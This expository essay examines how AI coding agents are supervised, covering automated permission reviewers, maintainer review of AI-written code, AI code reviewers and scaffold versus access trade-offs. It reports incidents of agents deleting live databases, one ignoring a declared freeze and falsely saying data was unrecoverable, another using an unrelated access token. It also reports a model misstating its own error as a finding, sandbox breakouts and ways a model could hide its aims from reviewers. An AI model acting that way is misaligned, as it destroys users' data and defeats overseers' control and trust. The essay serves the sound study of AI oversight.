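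These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall. Suppose, for example, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions, even though the percentage among flagged sessions is much lower for auto mode.

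The users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual sessions look worse. The comparison is still useful because, unlike the testers' study, it covers real projects. Both are evidence that manual approval often fails to prevent serious mistakes, but the comparison is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the lower figure.

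### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Automated reviewers do much worse when a user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared system where some jobs belonged to other people. An early version of auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some of these were of a kind that the reviewer does not examine, but it still allowed 70% of those it did examine. Ji and colleagues say their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous in order to make them hard.

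In November, Yang and colleagues used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the actions the user had authorised. The agents proposed different actions, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the three products.

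In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, neither the request nor any tool result stated the rule the action broke. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects but did not say that only the user's own files should be deleted. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating what the agent could change, and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

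| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas Anthropic's choice between a quick and a careful decision reduced one and increased the other. With the original requests, switching Codex to a more capable reviewer model raised the number of misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and the user's intentions, but no model can reliably apply a limit it hasn't been given.

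Reviewers still made some errors even when the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. It sometimes rated an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed small. Reviewers' decisions also vary between attempts. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its original approval rate of 54% could easily have been 42% or 67%.

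Clear limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits included from the start, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers had taken each sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits in advance and would sometimes forget one.

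A user who asks for a clean-up knows which files they meant, even if they never wrote it down. Anthropic's study could not measure this advantage, because its testers had no private intentions about the code and the dangerous command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it. Automated reviewers seem much better than people at catching that kind of command among many harmless ones, but an attentive user may still do better when an action looks ordinary and is wrong only because of something the user knows.

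### What the companies do not promise

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the reviewer could allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear or when it had too little information about the agent's environment, and recommended running the agent in an isolated environment. In its account of the design, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

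This advice is consistent with the study of 1,053 testers, which compared auto mode with what people typically do, not with a specialist who expects trouble and has time to read one important command. Few people can review prompts that carefully all day, so an organisation that follows the advice has to decide which actions should get this kind of review.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as a guarantee of security. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved some commands it should have refused. The company is working on these cases but does not expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty.

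OpenAI also says that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. OpenAI therefore recommends other monitoring for that risk, including checks on the model's written reasoning. Auto mode covers more actions but has a similar weakness. It judges one action at a time, so an agent could spread a harmful plan over several steps that each look acceptable.

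## What human review of finished code adds

Besides any checks on an agent's individual actions, most software projects have someone review the finished code. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges it into the shared code, asks for corrections, or rejects it.

Human review of finished code covers only the code. Suppose an agent fixes the bug in auth.ts with three correct lines, but also opens a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside website. The pull request contains only the three lines, because reading a file and sending data don't change the code. To detect the leak, someone would have to check the record of the agent's tool calls. The review also comes too late to prevent actions with immediate effects, such as deleting rows from a live database.

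A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss flaws in the finished change. Each edit may look harmless even though the change duplicates a function the project already has, or fixes a bug in one place and leaves it in another. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggested that people who are careful about approving actions may neglect to review the finished code, and vice versa.

### METR's study of merge decisions

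METR published a study in March 2026 of how much maintainers notice that automated tests miss. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models running in the same scaffold, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

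The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their decisions. On average, the models' merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below their automated score. That gap is about nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

METR needed the correction because two maintainers, or the same one on different days, may disagree about a change. It also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% gets a corrected rate of 50%. Without this step, the average gap would have been 34.9 points.

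The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate for the model in that example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The human changes also had an advantage, since their authors could usually revise them in response to comments before the projects accepted them.

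The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as poor code quality. Others solved the reported problem but broke something elsewhere, and some passed the tests without properly solving the problem. These failures carry different risks. Awkward code mostly slows the maintainers down later, whereas a change that breaks a working feature can affect users as soon as the project releases it.

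The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due only to code quality, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often failed the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also converted its results into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but the exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

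Some features of the study favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it removed debugging files the agents had left behind. But the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that projects usually run on new changes. The gap ranged from 18 points for the scikit-learn project to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

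The runs also used an older scaffold. METR took them from Epoch AI, which upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and saw scores rise significantly. METR guesses that the older scaffold lowered the automated scores and the merge rates about equally, so the gap between them would be about the same with the new one.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests require details that the request never mentioned and so reject working solutions, while others check too little and pass incomplete ones. Overly strict tests seem to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

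### Feedback as a source of capability

METR does not conclude that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompts and elicitation could likely fix many of the remaining problems, such as poor code quality.

Review can therefore help an agent achieve more, as well as stop bad work. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, of which a maintainer would merge 50. If the maintainer only accepts or rejects, the project gains 50 changes. If the maintainer's comments let the agent repair another 20, the project gains 70 with the same model, scaffold and tools. In this example, an organisation that cut back on review to save time would lose those 20 changes and might also take on more risk.

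METR's data give a rough idea of how much there is to gain. Before the correction, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score. The gap fell to 23.8 points when METR counted every change the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. If all the changes they would merge were above that mark, about a third of the rejected changes that had passed the tests were nearly ready (11.1 ÷ 34.9). A single round of comments might be enough for many of them. But the ratings measured progress, and the last 20% might be the hardest part for an agent.

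No agent in the study received comments, so METR could not measure how many rejected changes an agent would repair. METR proposes a study that would come closer, comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change. The exam results described earlier suggest that comments would help, since models gained far more from repeated attempts when researchers told them whether each answer was right. A maintainer's comment provides more information because it usually explains what is wrong.

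Most coding benchmarks leave out human review. OpenAI points out that the code changes these benchmarks are built from often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The benchmarks give a model the original problem and compare its first draft with requirements that may have emerged during those exchanges.

A project can save some of this effort by putting its recurring review comments in a file of standing instructions for the agent. Review is still necessary, because even when a benchmark supplies such guidelines with every task, agents produce code that maintainers would reject.

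### Benchmarks built on maintainers' standards

That benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, for which more than 20 open-source developers turned their own review standards into grading rules, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some rules are "blockers", requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change's score is the weighted share of all the rules it satisfies.

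The grading software runs tests, checks that the change touches only what it needs to, and has a language model judge qualities such as readability. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug.

One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would reach the file. Under the task's rules, this is a reason to reject the change.

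Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers per task set than the original. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one piece of code and a neighbouring piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Weaker models lost more. Grok 4.7, for instance, fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

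That figure is not a merge rate, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share of Fable 5.2's changes that cleared every blocker must therefore be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The figure also can't be compared directly with METR's results, because the tasks are different and no maintainer read each change. A maintainer might notice a fault that no rule covers, but the scoring would not penalize it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info".

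Epoch AI has had people judge how well models do its staff's work, which includes much more than code. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a round of tests in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt, with no human help.

The two leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would reject or send back work of that standard from an employee, and a person has to find and fix each mistake. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met Epoch's standard for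 employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake would have been easy to miss from the conclusions alone, but a reviewer could have caught it by checking how the experiment had run.

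For some tasks, an agent's first attempt is usually good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### When agents write more code than people can read

Agents can produce code much faster than people can review it. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), who works on code review at OpenAI, warned that the volume of code is growing exponentially and human attention may not keep up. People could eventually stop understanding what their own software does, and more subtle failures could go undetected.

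OpenAI uses an automated code reviewer that reads pull requests and comments on likely bugs, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in a blog post. It is separate from Auto-review, which decides whether an agent may take a particular action. By late 2025, the code reviewer checked every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. They want it to make the comments that maximise

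P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose fixing a bug now would save an hour, checking a review comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 6), while one with a 20% chance loses 10 minutes (12 − 10 − 12). If fixing the bug now would save ten hours, even a comment with a 10% chance of being right saves 36.5 minutes on average (60 − 10 − 13.5). The right balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms therefore depends on what the code is for, and OpenAI lets developers adjust it with written instructions for each project.

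Tool access makes a large difference to a model that reviews code, as it does to the agent that writes it. Most earlier review systems gave the model little more than the changed lines, which is fast but hides how the change interacts with the rest of the project. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it read the whole project and run code. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

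In use, the automated reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Comments from software can therefore lead to revisions much as a maintainer's comments do. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed or how often a revision fixed a bad change. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but gives no numbers.

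### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

The Codex model that writes code also reviews it, with different instructions. If it misunderstands how some software works, it may write a bug and then approve the bug for the same reason. If 5% of an agent's changes contain a serious mistake and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 1% of all changes get through with a serious mistake. If the reviewer catches only 40% because it shares many of the writer's misunderstandings, 3% get through. Testing the reviewer on human mistakes would not reveal this difference.

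Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI gave an AI reviewer different token budgets and measured how many known bugs it found in the company's own code. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. But it consistently found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The reviewer may share Codex's blind spots, or Codex's bugs may be harder to find.

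The test could also have missed the reviewer's most important blind spots. The known bugs came from comments that an earlier version of the reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test could not have included a bug that both versions overlook.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human code, and so far they consider it similarly effective on both. This comparison is hard to interpret because a drop in the problems found in Codex's code could mean either that the code had improved or that the reviewer had become worse at spotting its faults.

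In Hong's November tests, the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution. A reviewer built on a different model from the one that wrote the code should share fewer of its mistakes, but the two could still have some in common if they were trained on much the same public code.

Trębacz said that some people had already begun to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, and might assume that code it approved was safe to release. If they read code less carefully as a result, the reviewer would have to catch the bugs they used to find as well as the ones they missed.

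Checking the reviewer's comments can also be slow. Trębacz described several comments, all on code Trębacz had written, that seemed wrong until an hour of close study showed that the reviewer was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments found the job hard because they did not know the projects. The people who maintain the code are usually best able to judge a difficult comment, but they also have the most agent-written changes waiting for review.

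## Does a weaker scaffold reduce the need for supervision?

Skilled reviewers are scarce, so organisations that use agents want to know which ones they can leave alone. An agent in a weak scaffold may look like a good candidate because it seems unable to do much. Here a weaker scaffold means one that gives the model less help, for example with planning, remembering earlier work or recovering from errors. The argument for supervising such an agent less has four premises:

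1. A weaker scaffold lowers what the agent can do.
2. The scaffold will stay weak.
3. An agent that can do less can also do less harm.
4. An agent that can do less harm needs less supervision.

### Where the argument works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a function throughout a copy of a small project. The agent runs in a plain loop that stops after 20 turns, inside a sandbox with no network connection and no passwords. If it botches the change, the programmer can delete the copy and start again. Approving every step would take longer than redoing the job, so the programmer can reasonably let the agent finish, then run the tests and review the result once.

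The weak scaffold provides some of the safety here. A cap of 20 turns limits how long a series of errors can run and rules out attacks that take many steps, such as the one on AISI's simulated corporate network.

The sandbox and the spare copy matter more, though. If the programmer ran Codex or Claude Code in the same sandbox, the worst result would probably still be a ruined copy. If the programmer instead gave the plain loop the password to a live customer database, a single bad command could do serious damage.

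### Whether simple scaffolds are weak

Simple scaffolds often perform about as well as elaborate ones, as mini-SWE-agent's scores and METR's comparison showed. Barbaste and colleagues also mention Agentless, which follows a fixed routine of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. Agentless never lets the model choose its next step, but it was competitive with full agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller coding benchmark.

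Removing parts of a scaffold can even improve an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The number of tools was therefore a poor guide to how well that agent would perform.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the scaffold matters a great deal. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and divide the variation in scores into three parts:

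Var(B) = variation between models + variation between harnesses + interaction.

The interaction term accounts for the fact that a scaffold may help one model more than another. Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness and interaction terms together exceed the model term on long tasks with leading models of similar ability.

On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and OpenAI's o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when testers moved it to Claude Code.

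Zhang and colleagues say a controlled experiment could refute their claim by finding more variation between models than between scaffolds. Liu and Han's experiment seems to do this, since changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold. But the claim covers only models of similar ability, and the seven that Liu and Han tested differed widely.

A weaker scaffold can therefore lower what an agent achieves, but a small scaffold isn't necessarily weak. An owner has to measure the scaffold's effect with the model and kind of task in question. Testing only easier questions could easily mislead, because in Starace's results the scaffold hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7 on those but mattered a great deal on harder ones.

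### How scaffolds change after the first test

A scaffold that tests as weak may not stay weak, because a user can add a tool, raise the turn limit or open the same project in another product. Barbaste and colleagues found that switching products is getting easier. Codex can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code, and OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI inside itself. An attacker with access to the model can choose the strongest scaffold available.

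Software can also strengthen a scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that started with a scaffold much like mini-SWE-agent and revised it automatically, using feedback from the agent's runs. The revised scaffold reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same method raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%.

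Ordinary updates can change a scaffold without the user deciding to change it, because most command-line coding agents update themselves or prompt the user to update. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such updates in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, which they hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

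The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest had the highest score. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

Chance explains some of the range in scores. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues repeated a run with nothing changed, 12.3% of the outcomes differed. That implies a standard deviation of about √(0.123/50) ÷ 2, or 2.5 percentage points, in a release's average over two runs. If all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst averages would typically be about 10 points apart. The actual gap was 16 points, so the updates probably had some effect on the score.

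The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. Depending on the release, it produced a code change in 52% to 94% of tasks and made 6.9 to 14.3 tool calls per task. One release came out a day after the previous one and also solved 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task, up from 7.3. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs correctly but not how the agent behaves.

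These results give the premise some support, because 35 releases did not turn a weak agent into a strong one. But the study covers only one product and one model. It also stopped every run after ten minutes, which could have hidden gains in the later releases because they took more turns.

Owners have to reassess supervision when an agent's behaviour changes, as well as when its score does. An owner might watch one release for a week and decide it needs little checking, then find that a later release takes twice as many actions on the same job. The earlier observations would be out of date even though the model and the success rate had hardly changed.

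### The Replit deletion

Some kinds of harm take very little ability. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent said the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin restored the data manually. The agent also explained its behaviour by saying it had panicked, but its false statement about recovery is a good reason not to rely on that explanation.

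The deletion was possible because Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which let an agent doing routine development reach real records, and because the freeze was only text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit's design had no way to enforce a freeze.

The details come mostly from the customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. The case shows that an agent with the right access can cause this kind of damage with an ordinary command, which a model in a very plain loop could also issue, but it involved only one scaffold, so it can't show how a weaker one would have behaved.

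Replit's main remedy was to narrow the agent's access. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the structure of the live database to match the agent's changes to the development database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval before it applies them. The user still has to read the approval request carefully, but it covers a few specific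 changes and comes at a predictable moment.

Less capability is more likely to mean less harm when the harm takes skill and persistence. An agent that loses track of a long plan is unlikely to break into a well-built network. But a weaker scaffold could increase the harm from accidents. Starace found that, on the harder questions, the two scaffolds with a planning stage made fewer tool calls than the plain loop and recovered from errors more often. The plain loop had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an agent in a plain loop takes more actions and recovers from errors less often.

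Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between when the scaffold detects a fault and when a correction reaches the model. This lag helps explain how a small error can grow. Suppose a database query returns an empty result because the connection failed, and the scaffold takes five steps to report the failure. The model may spend those steps acting as if the database were empty. A better model might cause fewer faults, but it can't respond to a fault that the scaffold hasn't yet reported.

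### What a bare scaffold leaves out

An agent that can do less harm may still need as much human attention, because some supervision is built into a good scaffold. Codex has permission rules, an automated reviewer and a sandbox, whereas mini-SWE-agent has only its two limits. A company that moved from Codex to mini-SWE-agent and also cut back on human checks would have less protection from both the scaffold and people.

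Other bare scaffolds may lack even those limits. If a scaffold keeps no log, nobody can find out later which files the agent opened. If it never asks for approval, a person has to watch the screen to stop a bad command. If it has no stopping rule, someone has to notice when the agent is stuck.

A simpler scaffold makes runs easier to review, though someone still has to save the record and read it. Mini-SWE-agent keeps all its messages in a single list, so a reviewer can read a whole run in order. A run that Claude Code splits among subagents is harder to follow.

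Owners also have little reason to remove controls to improve performance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues sorted the changes in each Qwen Code release by which part of the scaffold they affected. Releases that changed the security parts generally performed no worse than before, while drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the connection with the model or to the handling of old material. These are only correlations across 35 releases. A fuller scaffold may even make a model behave more safely, as OpenAI's follow-up to the Hugging Face break-in suggested.

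### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

Another possible reason to trust a bare scaffold more is that developers often test safety by putting questions directly to a model, so a model with little software around it should behave more like the one they tested. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras examined whether the results of such tests still hold when a scaffold is added.

Gringras gave six leading models questions from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a design in which a critic reviewed the first answer, and map-reduce, which split each question into smaller ones, gave these to separate copies of the model, and combined their answers. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed the 60,112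 that remained after removing empty answers and records with errors.

| Setup | Responses scored as safe | Difference from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat scores within 2 points of each other as practically equivalent. The ReAct and critic scaffolds met that standard. The map-reduce drop amounts to about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073).

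Much of the drop seems to come from the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually didn't pass the answer options to the model copies that did the work. When Gringras restored the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. The fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing, so missing options can't explain the whole drop. In a separate experiment, changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended could shift a score by about 5 to 20 points with the same scaffold, although the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

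The averages don't show how much the models differed. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average change was 0.4 points. A company that used either model in such a scaffold would learn almost nothing from that average.

The study provides little evidence about agents that act. The ReAct loop had only a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the text of the question, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs (3,517 of 14,441). No model could delete a file, spend money or contact anyone. A model might give unbiased answers in every scaffold and still run a destructive command if given a command line. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues, who found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did across 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings.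 Small effects on question-answering benchmarks are therefore no reason to expect scaffolding to have small effects on actions.

### Narrower access in place of a weaker scaffold

Narrower tool access is a much stronger reason to reduce supervision than a weaker scaffold. An agent without a password or a network connection can't change a remote database, however well it plans. This limit comes from the setup, so it doesn't depend on a test score, provided the sandbox holds and the owner knows what the agent can reach.

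An agent's access can also stay narrow, but only if someone keeps it that way. Users often loosen their settings, as the figures on broad permission rules showed, and a product update can change the defaults. But an administrator can lock the settings and check whether an agent still has a particular password. There is no comparable check for whether an update has made the agent better at planning.

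Restricting an agent's access also limits harm more reliably than reducing its ability, because the restriction applies equally to accidents, planted instructions and deliberate attacks. It doesn't prevent harm caused by the agent's output, though. An agent confined to a copy of a project can still write code with a security flaw, and the flaw reaches customers if a maintainer merges it. Narrow access therefore justifies fewer checks on individual actions, but the finished work needs as much review as before.

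Owners can easily overestimate how narrow an agent's access is, because that access can include every credential in the files the agent can read. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

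Counting tools is no better as a measure, because a single command line can reach more than a dozen specialised tools put together.

A simple calculation helps compare the effects of scaffold and access. If a task has probability p of including a damaging mistake, the mistake costs D, and a reviewer catches a share c of such mistakes in time, then checking the agent's actions saves an average of p × D × c per task. The check is worth doing if it costs less than that.

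The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches half of all damaging mistakes, that each check costs $2, and that an agent makes more mistakes in a weak scaffold. An agent with narrow access works on a copy of the project, and one with broad access also has the password to a live database.

| Scaffold and access | Chance of a damaging mistake | Cost of the mistake | Saving per check | What to supervise |
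|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, narrow | 1% | $50 | $0.25 | The finished work |
| Strong, narrow | 0.4% | $50 | $0.10 | The finished work and any attempt to leave the sandbox |
| Weak, broad | 1% | $50,000 | $250 | Every change to live data, with logs and limits added |
| Strong, broad | 0.4% | $50,000 | $100 | Every change to live data, and longer patterns of behaviour |

In both scaffolds, checking each action costs more than it saves when access is narrow, but saves well over its $2 cost when access is broad. Checks on the agent with the database password would be worth paying for unless the scaffold brought the chance of a mistake below 1 in 12,500. Real figures would differ, but access will usually matter more than the scaffold when broader access multiplies the possible cost of a mistake by hundreds or thousands.

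Supervision prevents little of the loss if the reviewer misses most dangerous commands. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of them. At that rate, checking the agent that has the weak scaffold and the password would still cut the expected loss per task by $68, but $432 would remain. Taking away the password would remove nearly all of that loss. If the job requires changes to live data, the owner could instead let the agent draft each change and have a person apply it.

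These figures cover only accidents. For deliberate misuse, or a model with harmful aims of its own, a strong scaffold with broad access is the most dangerous case, because the agent can carry out a long plan and reach the systems it needs. An agent with a strong scaffold is also harder to contain in a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke out of theirs. Scaffold strength matters for supervision mostly because it affects what the owner should watch for.

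### How far autonomy should go

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that the benefits of full autonomy are not clear enough to justify those risks. They prefer systems that leave people with some control. Their objection does not depend on how capable an agent is, so a weaker scaffold would not resolve it.

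Others would give agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. After losing its database, SaaStr recommended that agents start with minimal permissions and get wider access on this basis, but it still wanted explicit human authorisation for access to live data. Under this approach, an agent might begin with read-only access, then make changes to a test copy, and later make small changes to live systems.

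The main difficulty with the gradual approach is that it needs a lot of evidence. If an agent completes 300 independent tasks without a damaging mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example above, showing that the rate was below 1 in 12,500 would take about 37,500 tasks without such a mistake.

Those tasks would also have to resemble the work the agent will do next. Thousands of successful read-only tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it can delete data. The scaffold may also change before the owner can build up a record. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 288 releases of Qwen Code in 201 days, including early test versions. An owner can keep one version while collecting evidence, but would then miss the security fixes in later releases.

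The case for keeping people in control also has a weakness, because control can be nominal, as when a tired reviewer approves nearly every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues' position is most persuasive for actions that nobody can undo. For those actions, the gradual approach would also keep a person in charge for a long time, because the evidence it requires is so hard to collect. The two views differ in practice only once an agent has built up that evidence, and no published study has yet followed one agent, in one scaffold, for that long.
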